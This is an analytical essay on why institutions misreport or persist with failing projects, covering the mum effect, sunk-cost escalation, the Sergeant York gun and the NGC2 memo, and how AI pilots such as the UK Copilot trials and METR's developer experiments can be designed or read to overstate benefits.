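Researchers who study software projects call the reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect". Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which people read about a troubled project and say whether they would report it. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much harm would follow if the participant kept quiet and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly. They confirmed the central finding that people who think someone should report bad news feel more responsible for reporting it, but only for reports inside the organisation. Several other results differed. Seeing wrongdoing had no significant effect on how responsible people felt, and those who felt more responsible were more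 reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, the reverse of the original finding.

Another experiment fits the decision rule closely. In *Reporting bad news about software projects*, Tan, Smith and colleagues (2003) ran matching versions in the United States and Singapore. They varied whether an organisation rewarded or punished people for reporting bad news, which corresponds to C, and whether the news could stay hidden, which corresponds to p. The prospect of reward or punishment influenced the Americans more than the Singaporeans, while the chance of hiding the news influenced the Singaporeans more. The participants were apparently 162 American and 192 Singaporean professionals taking evening master's classes. They risked nothing by choosing the honest answer, so real employees may well be less candid.

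Surveys of people on actual projects show similar results. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, by Keil, Smith and colleagues, draws on 14 studies in which at least one of them took part. Among about 250 team members on state government projects, those with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport, as the career model predicts. In a larger survey, project managers gave more optimistic reports when the executive above them had more power over their future careers. Other studies in the set found that people were less likely to report a problem if they were responsible for it or thought there was still time to fix it.

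These studies predate the current AI mandates, but in one of them project managers said they would be less willing to report truthfully on the "brainchild of someone in senior management who has repeatedly championed the project". One interviewee said that telling an executive vice president to drop a favourite project would be "career suicide". This is good reason to expect staff to be less candid about a tool that a secretary or chief executive has ordered everyone to use, though we can't say from this how much less. At MedTech Corp, branches did complain to headquarters about the AI target, but only about the time it took, which is safer than saying that the AI assistant isn't worth using.

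Nobody knows exactly how often people misreport the status of projects. Keil, Smith and colleagues report that project managers write biased reports 60% of the time, and that the bias is more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. That would make roughly four reports in ten too optimistic. The 60% figure is one of the weakest in this literature. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014), by the same researchers, explains that it came from a simulation model, which relied on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 managers, and that it applies to high-risk projects.

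For that article, researchers spent ten months studying nine projects in one American state's government and interviewed 95 people. An oversight board audited every project and could cut off its funding. When the study began, the board rated eight of the projects "green", meaning routine, and the ninth "yellow". The researchers found misreporting in eight of the nine, so at least seven projects with misreporting had a green rating.

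Few of the tactics were outright lies. One team moved unfinished work into a "phase 2" and a "phase 3", where the auditors would not look at it. Another reported delays without explaining them, and the agency paid half the vendor's budget for a tenth of the promised functions. On a public-safety system that had already cost more than $25 million, staff answered only the questions the auditors asked. A senior official there told the researchers that "failure is simply not an option". The state needed the system to meet federal reporting requirements and had found no alternative.

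In several of these projects, auditing seems to have made staff less honest, although the decision rule predicts that a higher chance of discovery should make them more honest. Staff who thought the auditors unfair became more defensive. The auditors took this for deceit or incompetence and asked harder questions, and the staff then hid more. One manager on the public-safety project complained of "public humiliation" at the board's open meetings. The auditors had raised p in the rule, but they had also raised C. The exception was a project whose staff had met with the auditors and agreed what they were expected to report. One case is weak evidence that such agreements help, and the researchers chose the nine projects for variety, so the figure of eight out of nine can't be generalized to all software projects.

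In an experiment that compared Americans with South Koreans, the Americans were more willing to report bad news when they could blame an outside vendor, but the Koreans were not. Most institutions buy their AI tools from vendors, so some testers may find it easier to report bad results than if their own colleagues had built the system.

### The Army's "very high risk" memo

In September 2025 a US Army official reported in writing a very bad result for a system that the service's leaders were eager to have. The system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), is a new battlefield network meant to help commanders decide faster, partly by giving AI applications a common store of data. Anduril, a defense technology company, led the prototype team, which included the data company Palantir. In the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, Jesse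 Tolleson, the service's acting head of acquisition, said the contract demonstrated that the Army could "move faster, smarter, and in step with innovation".

Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo on 5 September. It described "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* lists some of them: any authorised user could see all the data, the system kept no log of what users did, and several third-party applications had severe vulnerabilities. Chiulli concluded that an adversary could probably gain lasting, undetected access, and that the Army must treat the system as "very high risk".

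The Army did not publish the memo, but the trade publication Breaking Defense obtained a copy, and the general press reported the story about four weeks after Chiulli signed it. Palantir's shares fell 7.5% in a day, according to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (2025). Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and the Army said it had dealt with the risks. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said staff had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work.

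Officials do sometimes report failure bluntly, even about a favoured program. The decision rule can explain this case fairly well. Chiulli was the prototype's authorizing official, the person who judges whether a system is secure enough to operate. Reporting security flaws is an ordinary part of that job, so C is low. Approving an insecure network would be dangerous for the official, because investigators of a breach would start with whoever had signed the approval. Chiulli was also not the program's manager and had no milestone to reach. Chiulli did have an official role in reporting bad news, and Keil, Smith and colleagues found that executives are more likely to ignore such news from people without such a role.

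Security flaws are also unusually easy to report. Whether a system logs its users' actions is a matter of fact, and a sponsor cannot argue that more staff training will fix a missing log. It is much less clear that anyone would have signed a memo saying that the network worked as designed but did not improve commanders' decisions.

The case is weak evidence of how often staff write such memos. The public knows about this one only because someone gave it to a reporter, and there may be many or very few others that nobody leaked. The bad news did not end the program. ExecutiveGov later reported that NGC2 was moving from prototype towards production, with Anduril in the lead and Palantir supplying the cloud data layer.

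## How money and reputation already spent change the verdict

The Army may have been right to continue with NGC2 after the "very high risk" memo. But leaders who hear bad news about a system they have already bought also have reasons to continue that are unrelated to its merits. They may put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already invested in it, which is called escalation of commitment.

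An institution should continue a project only if it expects the future benefit to exceed the remaining cost, regardless of what it has already spent. Suppose a ministry has spent 40 million on an AI system for handling claims, needs another 10 million to finish it, and expects the finished system to be worth 6 million. The ministry loses 40 million if it stops and 44 million if it finishes, so it should stop. The 40 million is a sunk cost, which the ministry cannot recover whatever it does.

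The same rule sometimes favours finishing a bad project. If the finished system would be worth 15 million, the ministry should spend the last 10 million, even though the whole project will lose 35 million and nobody should have started it. A program manager who commits most of the money before anyone has tested the system can therefore make continuing the right choice even when the test result is bad.

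### What the manager stands to lose

Suppose the manager who decides cares about losing the ministry's money only 1% as much as losing their own. Finishing the system wastes 4 million, which feels to the manager like losing 40,000. Stopping means admitting a mistake and, as a result, losing a promotion worth 120,000. The manager therefore finishes the system, and would do so even if it were certain to be worthless, because wasting the whole 10 million would feel like losing only 100,000.

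The 40 million already spent should not affect the ministry's decision, but it probably matters to the manager, because wasting 40 million is more embarrassing than wasting 400,000. Sunk costs can therefore influence even a manager who knows they are irrelevant.

Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) developed this idea formally in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*. In their model a manager knows more about a project than outsiders do, and abandoning it would reveal something about the manager's ability. A simple example shows how this works. Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers choose a good project 80% of the time and the others 40% of the time. If everyone abandons bad projects, the probability that a manager who abandons one is able is

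(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%,

while for a manager who continues it is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67%. A manager who privately learns that a project is bad can look much more able by keeping quiet and carrying on. Superiors who see through this will give less credit for continuing, but they may still think worse of anyone who stops.

The incentive to continue depends on the manager knowing privately that the project is failing. If everybody can see it, continuing no longer protects the manager's reputation and may damage it further.

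### Experiments, software projects and bad loans

Barry Staw tested the effect of personal responsibility in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Business students played a company executive who had to put research money into one of two divisions. Some made this choice themselves, while others were told that someone else had made it. They then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided a further $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the previously chosen division between $8 million and $10 million.

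These students may not have made a mistake, because a struggling division may need research money more than a thriving one. Michael Bowen similarly argued in 1987 that the feedback in this kind of experiment was often too ambiguous to show that continuing was an error. In *Escalation Bias* (1993), Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek found little evidence of the effect in seven comparisons with 365 participants. But *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, found that responsibility for the original decision did increase escalation on average. The effect is probably real, but it varies too much to predict what a particular manager will do.

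Software projects seem especially prone to escalation. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) surveyed information-systems auditors for *Why Software Projects Escalate*, and their answers suggested that 30 to 40% of projects escalate to some degree. The pull of being nearly finished distinguished escalating projects from others better than the other explanations tested. This pull is partly reasonable, since less work remains, but people often misjudge how much is left. The auditors were also judging in hindsight, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were.

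A bank executive who keeps a bad loan on the books can put off admitting that the loan was a mistake. In *Escalation at the Credit Window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left.

The new managers may have judged the loans more accurately because they had not approved them. But they also had a selfish reason to declare losses early, since people would blame their predecessors and later profits would look better. Both points apply to a new minister who inherits an AI program, so a change of leadership may get a useless tool cancelled sooner but may also get some useful ones cancelled.

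### The Sergeant York

The Sergeant York, also known as DIVAD, was an anti-aircraft gun the US Army wanted to protect its tanks from helicopters and low-flying jets. *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes how the Army tried to buy it quickly. The program began in 1977, and the Army hoped to have the gun in service in about six and a half years by combining components that already worked, including a tank chassis and a fighter jet's radar. Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics built competing prototypes with very little supervision. The Army planned to start production before development had finished and to do most of the realistic testing later still.

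The contract fixed the price of three yearly batches, but the Army had to order each by a set date, whatever the tests had shown. GAO found that this controlled costs well, but that officials gave the favourable prices too much weight when the gun was in serious technical trouble.

Ford won the contract in May 1981, although by most accounts its prototype had hit nine targets and its rival's had hit 19. One journalist's explanation, cited in a case study published by the Department of the Army (1988), is that an Army laboratory had counted explosions of Ford's proximity shells, which go off near a target, as direct hits, and had disqualified the rival's proximity shells for using a non-regulation fuse. GAO did not dispute the Army's preference for Ford, but thought both prototypes were so immature that waiting to choose might have been wiser.

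The first order was due in May 1982. A short test had not shown that Ford had fixed all the known faults, and the operational data required for the production decision would not be complete until November. The review board still approved production. According to the Pentagon's inspector general, it had seen developmental data made to look like operational data, with overstated figures for how fast and how well the gun could shoot.

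The Army had also planned a durability test of 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles. A GAO official told the Senate that the gun fired only about 3,600 rounds because of time limits, and covered less than 300 miles because its subsystems failed so often (Connor, 1984). The data sheet sent to Congress mentioned only that there had been fewer events than planned.

GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) urged the Pentagon to get an assessment of the continuing tests before placing the second order. It proposed the project manager as assessor because the Army's independent testers had not been involved enough to know the gun well. The Army placed the order, which brought the total to 146 guns. Ford delivered the first gun in March 1984, about five months late.

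Senior Pentagon officials then refused to allow a third order without more realistic tests. A five-day trial that July was inconclusive, and in September Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed further production. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) reported that General John Wickham, the Army's chief of staff, argued "we're stuck with it" because stopping would waste the $1.5 billion already spent. The article, by a fierce critic of the gun, pointed out that Wickham would retire within a few years and leave the consequences to someone else.

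### The 1985 tests and the cancellation

The decisive tests ended in June 1985. In the developmental test, the Sergeant York gun met 141 of 163 specifications. The operational test simulated air attacks on a friendly force in 51 valid trials, to compare the force's losses when defended by the Sergeant York and by the older Vulcan gun. To pass, the Sergeant York had to cut losses by 27 to 36%.

The Army evaluated the results three times. The center that evaluated them first concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational test agency then excluded some trials because it judged that the aircraft in them posed no threat. It concluded that the gun had met the standard, though it acknowledged weaknesses in the standard. The final, official evaluation found the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and left out those reservations. The more favourable verdict does not prove that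 anyone deliberately softened it, since the Pentagon told GAO that the first report was never meant to be final and that the last evaluators had more and better results.

DOT&E, then newly created, had monitored the tests and reviewed the same data. It agreed that the gun was better than the Vulcan, but found that the gun didn't adequately protect the force and broke down too often for combat. Even the Army's test agency had found that the gun was available at most 64% of the time, against a requirement of 90%. The agency estimated availability at 33% when it included administrative and supply delays.

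Weinberger accepted DOT&E's assessment and cancelled the program on 27 August. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe*, he said the gun offered only "marginal improvements" and was "not worth the additional cost", and that stopping would save $3 billion. He applied the correct rule, which is to compare future benefits with future costs.

Weinberger's incentives had also changed. Congress would release money for the gun only if he certified that it met its contract specifications. Time quoted a congressional aide who thought Weinberger had to cancel it to keep his remaining credibility with legislators. By then, continuing the program probably threatened his reputation more than cancelling it did. He had also inherited the program, although production began while he was secretary.

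The Army had a better argument for finishing than Wickham's. In the days before the decision, Stars and Stripes (1985) reported that one option was to buy only the next 117 guns, which would have brought the total to 263. The Army told Weinberger this would cost another $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly*, and people in the Defense Department and industry expected cancellation to cost about the same. Factories had already made many of the parts. If both estimates were right, the Army could have had about 200 more guns for roughly the cost of canceling.

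The costs of cancelling should count in the decision because the Pentagon could still avoid them. Weinberger put the program's final cost at $1.8 billion, but the Los Angeles Times could not establish who had made that estimate. The actual cost was $1.445 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989). The Army had spent about $1.2 billion before the cancellation, so roughly $245 million remained to be paid, if the two figures are comparable. The Army's estimate therefore looks reasonable. But even if the guns were free, they would need crews, maintenance and spare parts, so the case for finishing the program still depended on whether they would protect anyone.

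### The disputed standard and the legends

The Army complained that the operational test was unfair. The contract called for a gun with a range of four kilometres, the greatest distance from which planners had expected enemy helicopters to attack. Later intelligence suggested that Soviet helicopters could fire from six kilometres, and the Pentagon tested the gun against that threat. James Ambrose, the under secretary of the Army, told Stars and Stripes (1985) that a gun with a four-kilometre range obviously could not hit anything at six, and that Soviet pilots would struggle to hit targets from that far away in Europe's hills and clouds.

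Ambrose had overseen the gun's development as a vice president of Ford Aerospace, so he was hardly neutral, but Washington Monthly's critic also considered very long helicopter ranges unrealistic. The complaint about range is fair if the question is whether Ford delivered what the Army had ordered. But Weinberger had to decide whether to buy more guns, so he needed to know how they would perform against the enemy of 1985. If the Army was right about Soviet pilots, the test probably underrated the gun, but the distance of the helicopters doesn't explain its poor availability.

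Some of the most famous stories about the gun are less certain than its test results. *The Sergeant York gun* (Adam, 1987) warned that not all of them were necessarily true. In one story, the gun mistook a latrine fan for a helicopter. That incident may well have some basis, since Washington Monthly reported that Ford officials had asked the reporter who broke the story to call the fan a "building fan" or an "exhaust fan".

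In another story, the gun swung towards a reviewing stand full of officers at a demonstration in February 1982. Defense Media Network's much later *DIVAD Wasn't a 'Cure All,' After All* places this after the 1984 tests and adds congressmen and several minor injuries. Reporters also suggested that the Army had faked hits by blowing up target drones from the ground. An eyewitness cited in the Army's case study said the gun had hit the drones and knocked them out of control before a safety officer detonated them. The Army did fit radar reflectors to a target helicopter in 1984. Army officers said this was to imitate larger Soviet helicopters, but a Pentagon radar expert told Washington Monthly that the reflectors amplified the signal far more than was needed for that purpose.

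Buying quickly does not by itself explain the gun's failure. The Army used a similar strategy for the Multiple Launch Rocket System and fielded it in just over six years. But that weapon was simpler, and its schedule included an operational test before full production.

### What makes an AI rollout hard to stop

An institution that adopts AI can face the same pressures. Suppose an agency signs a three-year licence that it cannot cancel, and learns after a year that the tool slows its staff down. The fees for the remaining two years are effectively sunk, because the agency must pay them whether or not anyone uses the tool. Money spent on a data centre is sunk too, but the computers may have other uses, which the agency gives up if it keeps running a poor system on them.

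Cutting staff makes an AI tool more expensive to abandon. If an office dismisses 50 clerks because it expects AI to do their work, and recruiting and training each replacement costs 20,000, going back would cost an extra 1 million. That is a good reason to keep a mediocre tool, but the office created that expense by cutting staff before it knew whether the tool worked. Closing an older system can have a similar effect, as when the CDAO shut down GAMECHANGER and moved its users to GenAI.mil.

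A public promise mainly makes stopping more damaging to the leader personally. A chief executive who has told investors that AI will replace a department has more to lose from a bad result than one who has announced a trial.

Some companies have nevertheless reversed course. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Siemiatkowski had promoted the original policy, so a reversal does not always need a new leader. Klarna could also keep the assistant and add people gradually, which was cheaper and less embarrassing than abandoning AI.

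The Commonwealth Bank of Australia needed more outside pressure to change its mind. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. The staff who answered the phones knew how busy they were, and the union let them contradict management as a group. The bank also reversed its decision early enough to offer people their existing jobs back.

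By August 2025, Taco Bell had put AI order-takers in more than 500 drive-throughs. That month, its technology chief, Dane Mathews, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was reconsidering where to use them, and suggested that people might do better at busy restaurants. The restaurants still had employees who could take orders, so Taco Bell could switch back without hiring anyone.

All three companies changed how they used AI but kept using it. Their customers or staff could also see the failures directly, while an internal tool that makes reports slightly worse may never attract that kind of attention. These are the reversals that became public, so we can't infer much from them about how often companies keep using a tool that doesn't work.

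### When it is right to persist

A sponsor may object that AI models improve so quickly that a tool that fails today could be worth having next year. Under the rule, expected improvements do count as future benefits. But an institution that drops a tool can usually return when a better version arrives, so it should count only what it would gain by keeping the tool instead of dropping it and returning later.

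Suppose keeping a poor tool for another year costs an office 1 million, and there is an even chance that next year's model will be good enough to use. An office that stops now will pay for new training and a new contract only if the better model arrives. If restarting would cost 3 million, stopping has an expected cost of 1.5 million, so the office should keep the tool. If restarting would cost 1 million, that falls to half a million, and the office should drop it. What staff learn from the poor tool is also a reason to keep it, but only if it will help them use its successor.

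The improvement of AI tools can also be a reason to avoid long commitments. If next year's tool is likely to be better and cheaper, an institution that signs a three-year contract now may end up paying for a tool it no longer wants.

A sponsor who relies on future progress should be able to say how much progress to expect and by when. The Sergeant York's engineers had growth curves that showed how reliable each part of the gun should be by each stage. After the 1984 trial, DOT&E's deputy director told Congress that the fire control system was on its curve, but the armament, the power system and the vehicle's mobility had all fallen below theirs.

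## How a pilot can be set up so that it cannot fail

The Sergeant York could fall below its growth curves because engineers had drawn them before the trial. A program manager can avoid that risk without falsifying anything. Before any pilot, someone must decide where it runs, who takes part, how much help they get, what to measure, what result counts as success, what to compare it with and which mishaps count as failures. Each decision has several defensible answers. A manager who always picks the answer that favors the tool will end up with a pilot that could hardly have failed, and may sincerely believe the result.

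### Where the pilot runs

Suppose an AI tool raises output by 10% at half of an agency's offices and lowers it by 2% at the other half. Its average effect across the agency is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × (−2%) = 4%.

A pilot that runs only at offices in the better half will report a 10% gain, which is true of those offices. But suppose the tool costs the equivalent of 5% of output to run. The leader will expect a net gain of 5% everywhere, but a full rollout will lose 1%. The agency would do best to use the tool only where it helps, but it cannot learn where that is from a pilot that left out the other offices.

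This can happen even if nobody knows beforehand which offices the tool will work better in. A manager looking for pilot sites will naturally prefer offices with tidy data, reliable computers and a head who likes new technology, and the tool probably works better there for the same reasons. If the manager picked four offices at random from a large agency, there would be only a 1 in 16 chance that all four came from the half where the tool works better.

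Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, found this bias in trials run by Opower, a company that gives American households information about their electricity use to encourage them to save energy. The trials covered 8.6 million households at 111 sites. Each trial randomly assigned households to get the information or not, so it gave a sound estimate for its own site. But when Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the effect at the next 101, the predictions were substantially too high.

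The causes were ordinary commercial decisions. Electricity companies in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the program, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies also started with the households that used the most electricity, and the effect fell as they extended the program to others. An agency makes a similar choice if it gives its first AI licences to the staff who write the most reports.

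Repeating the pilot doesn't help if the agency picks every site the same way. Allcott points out that predictions can stay biased even after many replications. Researchers can adjust for measured differences between sites, but according to a World Bank blog post, they can rarely measure everything that matters, such as how cohesive the local social networks are.

Career incentives can make the choice of sites worse. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) studied the local trials that China's central government has used since 1980 to decide on national policies. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, they used 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 experiments by 98 central ministries and commissions. More than 80% of the experiments favoured more economically developed places, and Wang and Yang attribute much of this to misaligned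 incentives. Some of the preference may have been sensible, since a rich city can cope better if a policy goes wrong, but the results then show how the policy works in rich cities and not necessarily in poorer ones.

### Who takes part and how much help they get

Even at a typical office, a manager can fill a pilot with enthusiasts. The British Department for Business and Trade tried to limit this problem in late 2024, when it tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. It gave about 70% of the 1,000 licences to volunteers and the other 30% to staff picked at random (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025).

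They learned much less about the staff who had not volunteered. They asked licence holders to keep a diary of their Copilot use for a week. Of the 300 usable diaries, only 54 (18%) came from the random group of roughly 300 people, while 246 came from the roughly 700 volunteers, so volunteers were about twice as likely to return a usable diary.

The analysts found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, so they treated the responses as representative. But they could compare only people who had returned a diary, so people who ignored both an unwanted licence and the diary could not lower the average satisfaction.

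Pilot users also tend to get more help than their colleagues will get later. Suppose a vendor sends four specialists to support 200 users. An institution with 20,000 staff would need 400 specialists to give everyone the same support. If it hires 20, the pilot will have tested the software with more support than most staff will ever get.

In the Chinese experiments, Wang and Yang similarly found that local politicians put more effort into a policy during its trial than anyone could once it went national. They also concluded that the central government was "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting the results, because even with decades of practice it did not fully correct for the favourable sites or the extra effort. They think this may have distorted national policies.

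These findings come from one political system and mostly from policies that have little in common with software, so we can't use them to estimate how inflated the results of AI pilots are. But the incentive seems likely to carry over to AI. A department head who hopes for promotion under an adoption mandate has good reason to volunteer to host the pilot and then assign it the best staff.

Giving pilot users too little help would be an unfair test of the tool. At the Department for Business and Trade, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves Copilot were more satisfied with it, while the department's own training sessions mostly made no detectable difference. Practice may have helped, or people who already liked the tool may have spent more time learning it. A reasonable standard is to give pilot users as much help as the institution can afford to give everyone.

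### How much time Copilot saved

The department was also one of twelve organisations in a much larger Copilot trial, which gave licences to 20,000 government employees between September and December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. Four in five said they would not want to go back to working without it.

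The 26 minutes came from a survey that 7,115 people answered near the end of the trial. They each estimated how much time Copilot saved them per day by picking a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Officials averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges, counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes.

The survey had no answer for people who lost time using Copilot. A civil servant who spent an extra half an hour a day correcting its mistakes could choose nothing lower than "none or less than 5 minutes". If the officials counted that range at its midpoint, as they did the others, the lowest average the survey could have produced was a saving of 2.5 minutes a day, even if Copilot had slowed down every respondent. The cap at 60 minutes could have understated the savings, since some people may have saved more.

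The people who answered probably also used Copilot more than those who didn't answer. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas around 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If everyone who didn't answer saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 employees would be about 9 minutes (26 × 7,115 / 20,000). That assumption is surely too pessimistic, but the true figure could easily be well below 26 minutes.

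The Copilot trial was part of a government initiative to increase the use of AI, and it had no comparison group. The Government Digital Service cautions that people reported the savings themselves and that it couldn't tell how they spent the time they saved. But the limitations it discusses most are late licences, the Christmas holidays and staff who were too busy to learn, all of which would make Copilot look less useful than it is. It concludes that these did not change its positive findings.

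The analysts at the Department for Business and Trade also relied on users' estimates but asked for more detail. For each of 1,424 uses of Copilot, users recorded in a diary how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. If a user discarded the output, or did the task only because Copilot was available, the analysts counted all the time spent as a loss.

These corrections greatly reduced the estimated savings for some tasks. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell only slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.3. The treatment of new tasks may be too severe, since a task can be worth doing even if someone does it only because AI has made it easy.

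The analysts then watched eleven staff, six with Copilot and five without, carry out short tasks. A colleague who didn't know which staff had used Copilot scored the results for accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
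| Making PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

If the analysts had measured only time, Copilot would have looked better on three of the four tasks. One of these was the slides, where its users worked much faster but got most of the content wrong. On data analysis, its users were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had recorded a time saving. So few people took part that one unusually slow or skilled worker could account for any of these differences, and the analysts used the results only to supplement the diaries.

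The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had made staff more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. But it had collected little data on productivity, so these findings are weak evidence that productivity stayed the same. They are also compatible with a real saving of 26 minutes a day. Some users told interviewers that they had spent the extra time on strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

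A later evaluation by the Department for Work and Pensions builds on both reports. It looked at time saved, job satisfaction and the quality of work in a trial that involved 3,549 staff and ran until March 2025. Smith's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reports that the evaluation found benefits in task efficiency, job satisfaction and "perceived work quality". This last measure again depends partly on how well users can judge the tool's effect on their own work.

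### What developers believed in 2025

Some evidence suggests that they can judge it very badly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

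Afterwards, the same developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster. They were wrong by some 40 percentage points and had the direction backwards, so a survey would have shown a clear success. The slowdown itself is no longer a good guide to AI's effect, because the tools have improved enormously since then and the developers were working on code they already knew well. People may also have become better at judging AI's effect with experience, but that would need to be checked.

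The wording of a survey question can also affect the result. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the wording. People can use AI to quickly finish tasks they would never have bothered to do without it, so a manager who wants an impressive number can get one by asking about speed. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 experiment.

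### How good is good enough

A measurement becomes a test only when someone says which result would count as failure. The Sergeant York had to reduce losses by at least 27% to pass. The Government Digital Service set out to understand Copilot's value, but did not say how small a saving would have led it to advise against buying the licences.

If a licence costs 250 a year and an hour of staff time costs 30, the licence pays for itself by saving 8.3 hours a year, or about 2.3 minutes in each of 220 working days. The lowest average that the government's survey could have produced was apparently 2.5 minutes, so a tool that saved nobody any time would have met that threshold.

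A manager can also set a strict threshold and then run too small a pilot to enforce it. Suppose an AI assistant makes a serious error in 5% of cases, and the rule is to reject it if it makes even one during the pilot. The assistant has a 36% chance of passing a pilot with 20 cases (0.95²⁰), but only a 0.6% chance of passing one with 100.

However, small pilots don't always favor the tool. If the rule requires clear statistical evidence of a benefit, an assistant that saves everyone a few minutes a day will probably fail a pilot with forty people. If the rule instead requires clear evidence of harm to reject the tool, a harmful assistant may well pass the same pilot. A manager can therefore get almost any verdict from a small pilot by choosing whether benefit or harm has to be proven, and that choice is easiest to make after seeing the results.

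### What to compare the tool with

The Department for Business and Trade formed its comparison group by asking each Copilot licence holder to name a colleague in a similar role and grade. This is convenient, and it means the two groups do roughly the same work. But someone who likes Copilot might name a colleague who is struggling without it, and nobody would be able to tell.

Random assignment avoids that problem only if people accept the result. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. It again chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR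 had ruled out AI.

One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand and two that take twenty hours each. AI shortens the five-hour tasks by 10% and the twenty-hour tasks to two hours each, which cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the five-hour tasks, the experiment will find a saving of 10% instead of 50%.

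The measured effects were small. Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample and of 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers. METR called its data an unreliable signal and thought the true benefit was probably larger.

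Reluctance to work without AI was probably not the only cause. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away developers who would have worked without AI for more money. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

In this case the bias in the design ran against AI and came from the participants rather than a sponsor. An institution that waits until everyone depends on a tool may also struggle to find people willing to work without it. If those who are unwilling drop out, the tool will look less useful than it is, and a sceptical manager could cite the result as easily as an enthusiastic one could cite a survey of volunteers.

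Researchers have since tried to estimate AI's effect on output without a control group that works by hand. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from a report that contributors at the AI company Anthropic were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the rest of the job has not sped up, a standard economic model implies that total output has risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and people may ask it for code they barely need. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. The estimate also lacks a randomised comparison, so it depends heavily on how much an extra line of code is worth.

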